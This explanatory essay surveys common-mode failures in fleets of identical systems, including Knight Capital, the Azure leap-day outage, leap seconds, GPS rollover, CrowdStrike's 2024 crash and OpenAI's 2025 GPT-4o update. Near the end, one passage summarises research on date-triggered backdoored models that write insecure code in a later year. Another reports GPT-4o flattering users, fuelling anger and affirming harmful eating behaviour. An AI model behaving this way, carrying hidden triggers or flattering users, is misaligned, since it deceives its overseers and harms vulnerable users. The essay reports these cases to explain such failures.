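The fund company's program sold in proportion to trading volume, the arbitrageurs' programs compared two prices, and a stop-loss order is just an instruction to trade once the price reaches a set level. Each probably did what its owner had set it to do, and nobody has suggested that they shared a bug. They were connected because they all read the same prices and volumes, and every trade by one changed what the others read next. This is contagion, although the programs sent each other no messages. They also shared a bottleneck, the small number of contracts that anyone was willing to buy and keep.

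So the flash crash is a poor example of identical copies failing together, but it suggests that the obvious remedy, using different models, may not be enough. An operator who replaces half of a fleet with a different model removes some shared flaws, but if all the copies still act on the same market, the actions of one can set off the rest. Identical copies might well have done worse, because if all the fast traders had used one program with one limit on its holdings, they could all have stopped buying in the same instant.

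The fall lasted about 13 minutes from the start of the order, and the worst of it took only a few. Regulators took almost five months to publish their full explanation, so waiting for a diagnosis before intervening would have been too slow to stop the fall.

### The server that missed an update

Knight Capital, a broker in New Jersey, handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On the morning of 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because it installed software incorrectly. The details come from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

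Knight sent many of its orders to the exchanges through SMARS, a system on eight servers that split each customer's order into smaller ones. In 2003 Knight stopped using a SMARS function called Power Peg but never deleted it. Power Peg was built to keep sending small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. Without the counter, Power Peg would have kept sending orders indefinitely, but nobody noticed the fault because the function was not in use.

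In July 2012, Knight prepared for a new trading scheme at the New York Stock Exchange. Its programmers wrote code to replace an old function called Power Peg, and they reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. An order with this flag would now go to the new code on any server that had it, but a technician failed to copy the code to one of the eight servers. Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check the technician's work, and no one checked it.

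Knight had installed the code on a few servers at a time over successive days from 27 July. This resembled a staged release, in which an operator sends a change to a few machines first and extends it to more only if nothing goes wrong, but it tested very little. The exchange's scheme did not start until 1 August, and nothing could go wrong until customers sent orders with the flag.

### Forty-five minutes

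The first warning came at 8:01 a.m., when an internal system began sending e-mails with the words "Power Peg disabled" after some early orders had reached SMARS. It sent 97 of them to a group of Knight's staff before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these e-mails as alerts, and staff did not usually read them. The SEC concluded that the e-mails could have allowed Knight to fix the problem before it cost anything.

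When the market opened, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending small orders without registering that it had already bought or sold enough. SMARS turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not have in 74 others. In 37 stocks, Knight made more than half of the trades and the price moved by over 10%.

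Senior staff saw at the opening that a huge position was building up in one account, but they could not tell where the trades were coming from because the account collected them from several sources. Their monitoring screen lagged when trading was heavy, and it did not display the limits it was supposed to help them watch. Knight also had no written procedure for such an emergency, so its technicians searched for the fault while SMARS was still connected to the market.

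The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked it to anything that could stop orders. At an even pace over the 45 minutes, the unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million every second, so an automatic shutdown set at that limit would have stopped the trading almost at once. At the same pace, a person with the authority to disconnect SMARS would have prevented more than three-quarters of the trades by doing so after ten minutes, even without knowing what was wrong. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

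### How the repair spread the fault

The technicians suspected the new code, a natural guess on its first day of real use, and removed it from the seven servers where it was working. That left those servers running the older version, which still contained Power Peg. Customers' orders were still arriving with the flag, which now started Power Peg on those servers as well.

AT&T had also gone back to an earlier program after its 1990 failure, and in that case it was the right remedy. An older version is safe only if everything it interacts with is the same as when that version last worked. At Knight, the customers' orders had changed, and no one had told the technicians to stop the orders first. The SEC did not establish when the technicians removed the code or how much of the loss resulted from its removal.

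Until then, the fault had come from a difference between the servers. If all eight had run the new code, there would have been no incident. Knight is therefore an odd example of copies failing together, and the speed of a single faulty server explains at least part of the loss. The repair brought the incident closer to a common-mode failure and removed the technicians' best clue, which was that seven servers worked and one did not.

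The losses nearly bankrupted Knight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013), and by July 2013 it had merged with another trading company. Knight had received a milder warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders.

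## A leap-day error in every cluster of Microsoft's cloud, 2012

At 4:00 p.m. Pacific time on 28 February 2012, five months before Knight's loss, all the computing clusters in Microsoft's cloud lost the ability to start new virtual machines. The cloud, then called Windows Azure, used Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), in which 29 February was just beginning. Most customers waited 13 hours for a repair. A mistake in part of that repair caused a second, more damaging outage that took almost another day to fix.

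A virtual machine is a program that imitates a complete computer, so one physical server can run several customers' systems at once. Azure grouped its servers into clusters of about 1,000, and a program called the Fabric Controller managed each cluster independently. According to Microsoft's March 2012 post-mortem, the company divided the servers this way to keep certain kinds of fault inside the cluster where they began.

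### Adding one to the year

Every virtual machine contained a small Microsoft program, the guest agent, which had to connect to a matching program on the physical server, the host agent. The host agent needed a safe way to send customers' secrets, such as the keys that protect a website, to the guest agent. So the guest agent first created a certificate, a file with an encryption key and the dates between which the key is valid.

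The guest agent set its certificate to expire in a year by taking the current date and adding one to the year. On 29 February 2012 this gave 29 February 2013, which does not exist, so certificate creation failed and the agent shut down.

This mistake is easy to make. Microsoft's *Is your code ready for the leap year?* (2016) explains that programs in C and C++ often store the year, month and day as separate numbers, so adding one to the year produces no error. The date causes trouble later, when another function tries to use it, and programmers very often fail to check whether that function worked. Programmers can correct the mistake by testing whether the new year is a leap year and, if it isn't, changing February 29 to February 28.

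Machines that were already running had their certificates and kept working. A machine needed a new certificate when a customer launched an application, enlarged it or updated its operating system. It also needed one when the Fabric Controller moved it off a server that seemed broken, so a fault in new machines could also disable old ones.

### How automatic recovery spread the fault

The host agent waited 25 minutes for the guest agent to make contact. If it didn't, the host agent reset and restarted the virtual machine. After three timeouts in a row on a virtual machine that had never run any customer's code, the host agent reported the server to the Fabric Controller as faulty. This rule was sensible because no customer's program could have caused the timeouts and a guest agent with a software problem should have reported an error, which left the hardware as the remaining explanation. But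 this guest agent failed before it had connected to the host agent, so it couldn't report an error.

The Fabric Controller then took the server out of use, marked it for human investigation, and restarted all its virtual machines on other servers. Some of these machines had been working. On its new server, each machine needed a new certificate and failed, and 75 minutes later the host agent there reported that server as broken, though it too was sound.

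Suppose a cluster has a thousand servers, each running ten virtual machines, and when a server fails the controller moves each of its machines to a different server. The cluster loses one server after 75 minutes, ten more after 150 minutes, another hundred after 225 minutes and the rest after five hours. This was much slower than the AT&T failure, in which switches passed on their fault within seconds, but nobody could use the first 75 minutes because no alarm had sounded. Microsoft later listed the long wait among the things it needed to fix. Shorter timeouts would have raised the alarm sooner, but they would also have sped up the cascade unless the diagnosis improved too.

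Guo, McDirmid and colleagues (2016), in *Failure Recovery*, list the incident among outages that automatic recovery made worse. They explain that restarting a job elsewhere lets a failure reach machines it otherwise could not. They describe the Azure cascade as continuing "ad infinitum", but omit the rule that stopped it.

### The threshold that froze a cluster

When the number of servers awaiting investigation in a cluster reached a set limit, the Fabric Controller stopped moving virtual machines, stopped its own software updates and left the cluster for people to deal with. Like the five-second pause in E-mini trading, this automatic brake worked without any diagnosis. Normally only a few servers in a thousand are broken, so a large number in one afternoon probably have some cause other than ordinary breakdowns.

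SentinelOne's *The Azure Outage* praises the limit and says that without it the whole platform might have gone down. That seems plausible, although the fault moved more slowly through many of the clusters, which would have given staff some time to step in. The limit also meant that a server with a real hardware fault in a frozen cluster had to wait for a person, just as the other servers did.

A more specific rule could have taken effect sooner. Guo and colleagues suggest that recovery software should record how it identified each failure, so that it can detect a loop and do nothing. In Azure's case, when a virtual machine failed the same way on a second server, that was good evidence that the servers were fine.

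Health checks still make this kind of mistake. In September 2026, customers in Sweden had almost six hours of trouble with Azure's service for running OpenAI's models, according to Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026). A burst of traffic had used up the available network connections, so copies of a supporting program could not reach their database, which was healthy throughout. An automatic check treated those copies as unhealthy and kept restarting them, which left fewer to handle the load. Adding capacity did not help, and service began to recover only when engineers changed the check.

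### From the alarm to the repair

| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 February, 4:00 p.m. | 29 February begins in UTC and new virtual machines start to fail |
| 5:15 p.m. | Clusters that were in the middle of an update reach the threshold, and alarms go off |
| 6:38 p.m. | Developers find the cause |
| 6:55 p.m. | Microsoft switches off customer management worldwide |
| 11:20 p.m. | The corrected guest agent is ready |
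| 29 February, 1:50 a.m. | Trials in a test cluster end |
| 2:11 a.m. | The fix succeeds in one production cluster, and Microsoft sends it to the others |
| 2:47 a.m. | A faulty version of the repair cuts seven clusters off the network |
| 5:23 a.m. | Microsoft announces that management is back in most clusters |
| 5:40 a.m. | Microsoft starts sending a corrected repair to the seven clusters |
| 8:00 a.m. | The seven clusters are mostly working |
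| 1 March, 2:15 a.m. | Microsoft reports all services healthy |

The alarms came exactly 75 minutes after midnight UTC because Microsoft was partway through installing new versions of the Fabric Controller and both agents. The error struck at once in the clusters it was updating, but elsewhere only when customers or the controller created machines. The update therefore caused some of the harm sooner, but it also warned staff while many other clusters had few failures. It is less certain how quickly staff responded to the warning. Laing (2012), who headed the engineering organisation, wrote in *Windows Azure Service Disruption Update*, a statement issued during the outage, that operations staff became aware of the problem at 5:45, half an hour after the alarms.

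Seventeen minutes after finding the cause, Microsoft switched off the functions that customers use to launch, change, stop and enlarge their applications. It had never done this before. Applications already running did not need these functions, and the shutdown kept customers from creating new machines that would fail and take good servers out of use. But it also kept customers everywhere from changing their applications, even in clusters with no sign of trouble. Microsoft later said it would build finer controls to disable some functions and leave others on.

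The damage up to this point was fairly small. Most applications with several virtual machines stayed available, with less capacity. *Microsoft Azure Global Outage Continues* (Sechrist, 2012), published that day, reported that under 3.8% of hosted services were affected, according to Microsoft's public status page.

Developers knew the cause by 6:38 p.m., but the fix did not go out generally until after 2:11 a.m. They spent more than four and a half hours planning and writing it and another two and a half testing it. SentinelOne says a total of 13 hours is long for what sounds like a one-line correction, and advises companies to rehearse emergency releases. A rehearsal might well have saved some hours, though the seven remaining clusters are a reason to test more.

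At 4:00 p.m. on 29 February it became 1 March in UTC, and adding one to the year gave a real date again. Even without a repair, the error would then have disappeared for four years. The fix restored normal service to most clusters about ten and a half hours before the date changed.

### The second outage

Seven clusters had just begun the update when the error struck. Most of their servers had the old agents and some had the new ones, and both versions of the guest agent contained the leap-day error. Microsoft put these clusters back on the old software with a corrected guest agent, instead of completing the update as it did elsewhere. SentinelOne thinks the new version might have been better for all of them, because engineers would then have had only one repair to build and test.

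Engineers tested a package containing the older host agent on a single server. The virtual machines started and seemed healthy, but nobody checked whether they could reach the network. They could not, because the package's networking component was written for the new host agent.

Microsoft normally took many hours to update a cluster because it changed only some of each application's machines at a time. This time it used what it called a "blast" update to change every server at once. At 2:47 a.m. every virtual machine in the seven clusters lost its network connection, including those the leap-day error had not affected. Some of the machines ran Azure's own services for checking logins and passing messages between programs, so applications in other clusters that used those services also failed.

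Sechrist gives the status page's figures for this phase as 37% of hosted services in the North Europe region, 28% in South Central US and 6.7% in North Central US. Silicon UK reported that the British government's new CloudStore website went offline during the outage and that Microsoft began moving it to a different Azure installation.

By 3:40 a.m. engineers were testing a corrected package, this time with a check of the network. Two hours later they sent it to all the servers at once, as before, because so many customers were waiting. It worked on most of them, but the rapid changes had left some servers corrupted, and staff spent the rest of the day restoring these by hand. They were still restoring servers in mid-afternoon, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Outages Hit Windows Azure; Microsoft Blames Leap Year* (2012).

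Microsoft finished this work about ten hours after the leap-day error would have expired by itself. If it had left the seven clusters frozen until the next afternoon, customers there could not have changed their applications or replaced the machines they had lost, but the machines that still worked would have stayed on the network. That comparison is easier to make in hindsight, but sending the package to one cluster first would have added little delay. The machines immediately lost all network access, so engineers would probably have noticed within minutes and spared the other six clusters. Microsoft had taken this precaution with its main fix half an hour earlier.

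### Why separate clusters and staged releases did not help

Dividing a cloud into separate parts protects well against faults that affect one place at a time, such as a power cut. But Amazon Web Services' *Minimizing correlated failures in distributed systems* points out that most systems still run exactly the same software on every server.

Azure's clusters used the same calendar and, except for the storage clusters, ran the same guest agent. The divisions between clusters stopped a cascade in one from spreading to the next, but this helped little because the date had already triggered the same failure there. SentinelOne concludes that the calendar was a single point of failure, a part with no backup whose failure brings down everything else. The storage clusters had the same date as the rest but escaped because they did not run the guest agent.

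A staged release could not have caught the error either, because staging finds faults that a change introduces, and this one was in both the old and new versions of the guest agent. Even in a slow release, every stage that ended before 29 February would have looked healthy. Sechrist dates Azure's launch to 2009, so 29 February 2012 was its first leap day and its operating record could not have revealed the problem.

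*Advancing safe deployment practices* describes Microsoft's current, more elaborate system, which has trial regions, a pilot phase and compulsory waits between stages. The waits are long enough to include office workers in the morning and people playing games in the evening, but no practical wait would be long enough to ensure that it included a leap day. The rules still allow a simultaneous release in some emergencies, and the 2012 repair might have qualified.

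The safeguards have had other gaps since then. *Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025) describes two outages in October 2025 in the network that carries traffic to customers' applications. In one, staff bypassed the protections during a manual clean-up. In the other, a bad configuration passed the health checks at every stage because it caused a crash only afterwards. In September 2026 a temporary pause expired on some updates that Microsoft had designed to go out gradually. Many of them resumed within a short time, causing failures in 33 regions.

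One defence against date errors is to test for them in advance. SentinelOne points out that running a whole test cluster with its clock set ahead takes a lot of work. Microsoft warns that the results can also be misleading, because genuine certificates and login systems stop working when the clock is wrong. It recommends writing programs so that a test can supply any date without changing the real clock. Testing the guest agent with 29 February would have exposed the error immediately, but someone had to think of trying that date.

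Each cluster could also run on local time. SentinelOne considers this messy and says it would spread a failure over a few hours at best. A few hours might have been enough, because Microsoft's developers found the cause in less than three, and midnight reaches Singapore 14 hours before it reaches Texas. But clocks that disagree would cause other errors, so this may still be a bad idea. Amazon Web Services prefers to add small random differences to the times at which servers do routine work or let their passwords expire. That prevents thousands of machines from acting in the same second, but it would have helped little here, because a virtual machine that started a few minutes later would still have started on 29 February.

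## Other dates and clocks that trip identical systems at once

At 4:30 a.m. on 6 December 2018, mobile data stopped working for all 25 million direct customers of O2, a British phone network. O2 took almost 23 hours to restore it completely. As in the Azure outage, a date triggered the failure on every machine at once, but this time the cause was an expired certificate.

At least five kinds of clock event can make identical systems fail at the same time: expiry dates, leap days, clock adjustments, counters that reach their largest value and start again, and schedules that start many jobs together.

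### A certificate inside the software

O2 used software from the equipment maker Ericsson to track phones as they moved. The software had a security certificate written into it and failed when the certificate expired, according to *O2 network outage* (2019) by Ofcom, the British communications regulator. Ericsson's *Update on software issue impacting certain customers* (2018) traced the trouble to two versions of the software, which customers in several countries were using. Tech Monitor (2018) estimated the number of countries at 11.

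O2's incident team was at work within 20 minutes but needed about 12 hours to find a fix. Most of the remaining time went on restoring services in stages, because a sudden return of all the traffic could have overloaded the shared network. A spare machine running the same software version would not have helped, because its certificate expired in the same second.

O2 had tested the software before accepting it, and Ofcom considered the testing robust. But nobody had told O2 about the certificate, and the tests were not designed to look for one. Ofcom concluded that O2 could not feasibly have done more. That seems fair, but Ericsson could have looked up the expiry date at any time. Ofcom now asks networks how they manage certificate expiry, and expects them to get assurances from their suppliers.

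### Leap seconds

The Earth does not rotate at a constant rate. Since 1972, timekeepers have kept UTC in step with the Earth's rotation by adding a second at the end of some Junes and Decembers, 27 times in all. On those days the last minute has 61 seconds. Many computers cannot represent the extra second, so they set the clock back by a second or hold it still.

The leap second of 30 June 2012 exposed an error in Linux, the operating system on a large share of the world's servers. Huston (2012) explains in *Leaping Seconds* that Linux kept a separate high-resolution timer, which missed the correction when the system clock gained its extra second and so stayed a second ahead. If a program then requested a half-second wait, the timer ended it immediately. Many programs requested another wait at once and kept repeating this until the processor had no time for anything else.

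PhocusWire's *Amadeus admits ALTEA crash was a result of Leap Second bug* reports that some of the affected servers belonged to Amadeus, whose check-in platform hundreds of airlines shared. The crash hit Qantas and Virgin Australia on Sunday morning, Australian time. Silicon UK reported that more than 400 Qantas flights were delayed by up to two hours while staff checked passengers in by hand. Reddit, LinkedIn and Foursquare also went down for a time, according to IT World Canada.

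A different error had affected Linux at the previous leap second, at the end of 2008. Some older versions froze when they tried to record a message about the leap second, because recording it could require the time, which the leap-second code had locked. Upgrading fixed that error but did not prevent the one in 2012. Huston points out that programmers tend to find and fix errors in code that runs often. Leap-second code had run about once every 19 months on average, with one gap of seven years, while the software around it kept changing.

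The last leap second, at the end of 2016, caused failures at Cloudflare, a company that helps direct web traffic, partly by looking up the numerical addresses behind website names. Graham-Cumming's *How and why the leap second affected Cloudflare DNS* describes a program that timed each lookup by subtracting the starting time from the finishing time. Lookups normally took a few milliseconds, so if the clock went back a second during one, the measured time was negative. After several such measurements, the program's running average could also become negative. The program then passed this average to a random-number function that fails when given a negative input.

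At the worst point, about 0.2% of these queries failed. The same second reached machines in all 102 of Cloudflare's data centres, but the error was in code that only some customers' websites needed, and it caused a failure only if a lookup was under way when the clock changed. A flaw and a trigger shared by every copy can still cause few failures if the trigger has to coincide with something else.

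Cloudflare's engineers confirmed the problem after 34 minutes. They tried the fix on one machine at 00:55 and in one data centre at 01:03, and by 01:23 it was in the data centre with the most errors. The two trials delayed the repair by less than half an hour.

### Different makers, same neglected second

Leap seconds also provide some evidence on whether a mixture of products helps. Electricity companies use devices that measure grid voltage many times a second and label each measurement with the exact time. Silverstein (2016), in *Leap Second Effects on Synchrophasor Systems*, collected reports of how these devices behaved when the leap second of June 2015 arrived. At one company, devices with one version of the built-in software stopped sending data for about 18 hours, those with a second version stopped for about 14 hours, and those with a third lost their time signal for two seconds.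 Another company found that some devices had added the second on time, some were a few seconds late, and some had never added it.

NIST, the US standards institute, tested eight devices through the same leap second. None handled it correctly, and their time differed from UTC for between 0.15 and 47 seconds.

Ericsson's expired certificate disabled only two versions of one supplier's product. Because the date was in the component, using a different component was a good defence. A leap second, however, happens to everybody, and programmers at many companies had neglected this rare event. Grid operators who mixed those companies' products saw a variety of symptoms, and Silverstein thinks this made the problem harder to solve because no simple remedy fitted all of them.

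At one company, the substation clocks added the leap second at the wrong time, so all the measurements seemed to arrive a second late. The central server's limit on delays was one second, so it rejected everything, ran out of memory and crashed. An employee restored the flow of data by raising the limit to two seconds.

Governments have decided to remove this trigger. On 15 October 2026 the General Conference on Weights and Measures, which sets the world's measurement standards, voted to stop inserting leap seconds from 20 May 2027 (Xinhua, *La CGPM décide de mettre en œuvre un UTC continu*, 2026). The permitted gap between UTC and the Earth's rotation will grow from 0.9 seconds to an hour (Dickinson, *The Leap Second is History. Long Live the 'Leap Hour'*, 2026). The committee that prepared the vote had endorsed the date in March (CIPM, 2026), which gave software makers more than a year's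 notice of when the change was likely to happen.

The original plan was to abolish leap seconds by 2035. 许 (2026) explains in *国际计量大会决定取消闰秒* that this was urgent because the Earth's rotation has been speeding up, and experts thought the chance of a negative leap second, a minute with only 59 seconds, would rise to 30% by 2035. There has never been a negative leap second, so every program's code for handling one would have had its first real use on the same day.

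### Counters that run out

GPS satellites broadcast the date as a week number and a count of seconds within the week. The week number has ten binary digits, so it returns to zero after 1,024 weeks, or about 19.6 years. According to the US government's *GPS Week Number Rollover*, this happened in August 1999 and again at 23:59:42 UTC on 6 April 2019. A receiver whose designers did not allow for the reset then reports a date almost twenty years in the past.

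US and international agencies had warned of the rollover, but some equipment failed anyway. Coyle, Clauer and colleagues (2021), in *The impact and resolution of the GPS week number rollover*, mention at least 30 delayed or cancelled flights, a crash of New York City's wireless network, and a communications failure in Australia's weather balloons. Thirty flights is a tiny share of a day's air traffic, though, so most aircraft receivers must have kept working.

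Coyle and colleagues ran six unattended research stations in Antarctica, which took the time from GPS and sent data home by satellite. Each had a watchdog, a program meant to step in if two hours passed without successful contact. It measured the wait by subtracting its starting time from the current time. When GPS set a station's clock back, the connection to home stalled and the watchdog's subtraction gave a negative number. The watchdog would have taken 19.6 years and two hours to reach its limit. It relied on the same clock as the connection it was guarding, so one wrong date disabled both.

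The team had an early sign of this in April 2019, when the stations lost contact around the day of the rollover. Restarting the software at the home end seemed to fix the problem, and the staff noticed the coincidence of dates but carried on. After the stations came out of winter hibernation in November, four of the six soon stopped working. In January 2020 a field team with half an hour on the ice cut one station's GPS cable and restarted the station, which was back in contact before their plane landed.

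No one could visit the other stations that season. Engineers wrote a program to log in as each station woke the following October and disable its GPS software before the software could change the clock. The program worked, taking 70 seconds of the roughly 90 they expected to have.

Cloudflare's program and the Antarctic watchdog both measured elapsed time with a clock that could go backwards. A safer program uses a counter that only goes up, or at least checks for a negative result, as Cloudflare's fix does.

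A larger rollover is due in 2038. Many older programs store the time as the number of seconds since the start of 1970, in a signed 32-bit integer whose maximum is 2,147,483,647. The count will reach that maximum at 03:14:07 UTC on 19 January 2038, and a second later an unprotected program will read the date as December 1901. The conversion that destroyed Ariane 5 failed for a similar reason, because the value was too large for a 16-bit integer. Newer systems mostly use 64 bits, but machines that stay in service for decades may not. Some failures will come before 2038, since a program that calculates the end date of a 20-year loan has had to handle dates past the limit since 2018.

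### Day 366

An error about leap years can cause a failure ten months after 29 February. On 31 December 2024, OneWeb, an internet service that uses more than 600 satellites, went down for 48 hours. *How a leap year mistake knocked out a OneWeb satellite* (Dossett, 2025) reports that OneWeb's owner, Eutelsat, blamed a calculation of the difference between GPS time and UTC that went wrong on day 366 of the year. A program that allows for only 365 days could work normally until 30 December and fail the next day.

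The error was in software on the ground, so having hundreds of satellites did not protect OneWeb's customers, just as extra clusters did not protect Azure's.

### Sharing a clock, and knowing the date in advance

Backups help least against date and clock faults, because the clock is the one input that every machine in a fleet is supposed to share, and engineers work to keep the machines synchronized. In the beta-factor model, b is close to 1 for such a fault.

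But operators can often know long beforehand when a date or clock could trigger a failure, which was impossible with AT&T's closely spaced messages or the sale of 75,000 E-minis.

| Kind of trigger | Example | Earliest possible notice |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | Ericsson's certificate, 2018 | When someone created the certificate |
| Clock adjustment | Leap seconds of 2012 and 2016 | About six months |
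| Counter rollover | GPS, 2019 | Almost 20 years |
| Calendar arithmetic | OneWeb, 2024 | Centuries |
| Scheduled start | Agents that start on the hour | When someone sets the schedule |

Knowing a date long in advance helps only if somebody realizes that it will affect the machine. O2 did not know that its software contained a certificate. Eutelsat presumably knew that 2024 was a leap year but did not realize that this would affect its systems.

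### Agents that start on the hour

Scheduling software lets people start AI agents at fixed times, and people tend to pick round ones. Cloudflare's *Schedule tasks*, a guide to the company's product for running agents, gives examples that include an hourly job, a daily report at 8 a.m. and a weekly one on Mondays at 9. Each schedule is sensible for one customer, but thousands of customers may choose the same minute.

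tianpan.co's *Event-Driven Agent Scheduling*, a blog post for engineers, describes a hypothetical company with 200 customer accounts, each with an agent that starts at the top of the hour. The agents exceed the model provider's limit on requests, the provider refuses them, and they all retry together, making the overload worse. Jobs for language models are slow, so a run can still be going when the schedule starts the next one, and two agents may then change the same records. Ordinary cloud software has failed in a similar way, as when the paused Azure updates of September 2026 resumed together.

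The peak load on a provider depends heavily on when agents send their requests. Suppose 100,000 agents each send 20 requests an hour, or two million in total. If they send them all in the first two seconds, the provider receives 1,000,000 requests a second. If they spread them evenly over the hour, it receives about 556 a second, or 1/1,800 of that rate.

Now suppose that the provider can handle 10,000 requests a second and refuses the rest. It could handle two million requests in 200 seconds. But many programs wait one second before the first retry and double the wait each time after that. If the agents all do this, the refused requests return in waves that are further and further apart. At most 20,000 requests succeed in each two-second wave, and only 12 waves fit into an hour. When the next hour's batch arrives, fewer than one request in eight has succeeded, although the servers have been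 idle for most of the time.

The usual remedy is to add a random delay to each start and each retry. If the agents start at random times within ten minutes, the provider receives about 3,300 requests a second and can handle nearly all of them. When a report has to be ready by 8 a.m., its agent can start at a random time between 7 and 8. Cloudflare's product also offers jobs that repeat at a fixed interval after their first start, and these stay spread out unless the operator started them all together.

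Besides schedules, agents can share reset times and retirement dates set by their provider. If a provider renews everyone's daily allowance at midnight, agents that ran out in the afternoon will all resume at midnight. Providers also retire old models on dates they announce in advance. After that date, every program that requests the old model by name may get an error, including backup copies that use it. If the provider instead redirects those requests to a newer model, the agents keep working but may all change behavior on the same day.

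### Staggered expiry and slower seconds

Operators can stagger the expiry dates of certificates, since random delays don't help once a certificate has expired. A company with 1,000 servers might spread the dates evenly over 20 weeks. If its renewal process is broken, 50 servers fail in the first week and the other 950 keep working while engineers find out why. Ericsson's certificate could not have been staggered this way, because every copy of the program contained the same one. Similarly, an operator can move a few agents to a new model weeks before the old one is retired.

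In 2005, Google noticed that some groups of its servers stopped accepting work during the leap second. Huston explains that Google then made its time servers slow all the clocks slightly, well in advance, so that they had absorbed the extra second by the time it arrived. If the change takes 24 hours, each clock runs slow by about 12 parts in a million, and computers routinely make corrections of this kind.

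The errors are still in the software and nothing sets them off, but the clocks are wrong by up to a second for part of the day. That hardly matters for a search engine, but a device that measures the power grid 30 times a second could give its measurements timestamps that are off by up to 30 readings.

### Testing a date before it arrives

A test with the clock set forward might have caught most of these errors, if engineers had chosen the right date. OneWeb's system would probably have passed a test set to 29 February, and Azure's guest agent would have passed one set to 31 December. Running a test system through several simulated years, one day at a time, is safer and would also reveal any certificate that expires during that period. Testing a counter such as the GPS week number also requires a simulated satellite signal.

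Part of this test is easy with a language model. Operators often give the model the date as a line of text at the start of a session, so a tester can change that line without touching any clock. At midnight, the date given to all the copies may change, which alters the whole fleet's input without a new release. The copies may still respond differently because of sampling. If an agent has to renew a contract for a year on 29 February, some copies may choose a date that does not exist and others may get it right, so one successful run for each date is not enough.

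A date can also trigger behaviour that someone has deliberately built into a model. In one experiment, researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave one year and insecure code when it gave the next. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. Such a model could pass every test that used the current date, and then all its copies could change behaviour at the new year.

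Testing a model with later dates would catch a simple date trigger. But researchers have also trained models to change their behaviour when they read news from after their training period. A tester who changes only the date would miss that trigger, and testers can't predict future headlines with much accuracy.

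## One faulty update for every user: CrowdStrike in 2024 and GPT-4o in 2025

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a small file to its customers' Windows computers, and about 8.5 million of them crashed, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then most of the crashed machines could no longer download a correction, and people spent days repairing them by hand. CrowdStrike chose when to send this trigger and how many machines would get it, whereas a leap second reaches every machine regardless of anyone's choice.

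### A list with twenty values

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a program that watches a computer for signs of an attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, and loads early in start-up so that it is running before any malicious program. Between releases of the sensor's code, CrowdStrike sends out files of patterns to look for, which it can write quickly when attackers try something new. Microsoft's certification programme tests each release with the pattern files that exist at the time, so it can't cover later files.

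CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a February 2024 release that added a new kind of pattern for detecting attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. These patterns had 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This did no harm for almost five months because the last field of every pattern held a wildcard, which matches anything, so the sensor never had to look up the missing value.

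The July file contained two new patterns, one of which had a real condition in the 21st field. The sensor tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20, so it read whatever was in memory past the end of the list. Windows can close an ordinary program that makes this kind of error and keep running, but it stops the whole computer when part of the kernel makes it.

CrowdStrike had tested the new kind of pattern in three ways: by hand, with 12 automated cases, and with a stress test. But all 12 cases had a wildcard in the 21st field, and the stress test used a pattern designed to match any value. For later patterns, the company relied on a program that checked each one against the definition. The definition called for 21 values, and the company had written the program as if the sensor would supply all of them, so the July file passed.

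Loading the file on one ordinary Windows computer would probably have exposed the error within minutes. CrowdStrike skipped this test and sent the file to all its customers at once. It has since introduced staged releases for pattern files and lets customers choose when to receive them.

### Why 78 minutes was too long

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). That was just after midnight in New York and mid-afternoon in Sydney. A computer that stayed off until 05:27 was unaffected. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* explains that computers running Linux or macOS were also unaffected because they do not use this file. A customer with a Linux backup could therefore have kept working.

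On average, about 109,000 machines crashed every minute. Withdrawing the file protected machines that had not yet received it but did not repair those that had. Because the sensor loads early in startup, those machines crashed again at each restart, usually before they could connect to the internet and download the corrected version. Some downloaded it after several restarts. For most of the others, somebody had to start the machine in a repair mode, delete the file and restart. If the disk was encrypted, that person might first have to find and type in a long recovery key.

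This meant that the number of available technicians limited how fast customers could recover. If every machine had needed 15 minutes of someone's time, the total would have been about 2.1 million hours, or a year's work for about a thousand people. Recovery was faster because each customer's staff worked at the same time, but a company with thousands of crashed machines and a dozen technicians still had a long queue.

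CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) credits customers and partners with bringing many systems back within hours. By 29 July, about 99% as many Windows sensors were online as before the update, and that number normally varies by about 1% from week to week. But the 99% includes all the sensors that never crashed, so it is a poor measure of how long the crashed ones took to recover.

### An update that flattered its users

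On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The update caused no crashes, but it made the model too ready to flatter people and agree with them, a fault that AI researchers call sycophancy. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the problem.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a longer account from 2 May, says that besides flattering users, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, citing a Bloomberg report, describes how ChatGPT supplied affirmations celebrating hunger to a user who requested them while pretending to have an eating disorder.

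In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said little about how the update had got through testing. Willison (2025) called that account "relatively thin" and later compared the longer second account to a good report on a server outage.

OpenAI trains these updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

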